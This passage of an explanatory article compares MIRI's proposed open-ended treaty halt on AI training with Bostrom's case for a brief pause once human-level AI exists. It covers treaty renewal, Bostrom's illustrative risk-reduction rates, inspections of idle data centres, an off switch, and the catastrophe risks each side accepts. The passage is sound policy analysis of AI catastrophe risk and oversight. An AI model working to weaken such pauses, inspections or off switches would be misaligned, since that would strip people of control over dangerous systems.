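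MIRI's leaders say they do not want a permanent halt. On the book's website, they write that humanity's descendants should be free to change themselves and explore the stars, and they reject the idea that people must choose between racing ahead and staying on one planet forever. These aims would not bind future officials. The draft treaty has no end date, and either the United States or China could block a higher limit, so the halt would continue by default. Negotiators could make the limits expire unless both countries renewed them. That would guard against a permanent ban, but it would let either country end the halt early by refusing to renew.

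### A short pause at a later stage

Bostrom advises moving quickly until human-level AI is possible and then pausing briefly before using it widely. He thinks a pause that came too early might seem pointless, which would make people less willing to stop when it mattered. A leading company could pause alone for as long as its lead lasted. If the United States and China were equally advanced, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers were idle.

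Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on the burst of safety progress he expects once the AI exists. In the models, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% a year for the next twelve. Together, these two periods cut the risk by nearly half. Afterwards the rate drops to 5% or 10% a year, and eventually to 2%. He chose these rates to illustrate his reasoning and did not measure them. If progress were steadier, a longer pause would look better.

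MIRI's main objection is that governments planning to stop at the last moment might stop too late. The dangerous model would also already exist when a late pause began, and if its developer decided not to use it, other countries could not verify that it had been deleted. Bostrom's plan would need reliable inspections and a quick way to stop training, so its supporters also have reason to want an off switch.

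Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, MIRI thinks leaders would probably want years to prepare for other problems, such as mass unemployment.

The two sides also accept very different levels of risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tests eight scenarios in which the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Safety tests then help leaders decide when to launch. Under the best policy, the average pause ranges from three months to five years across the scenarios, and the average risk of catastrophe at launch ranges from 4% to 21%. In five of the eight scenarios, that risk is above 10%, a level MIRI calls unacceptable.
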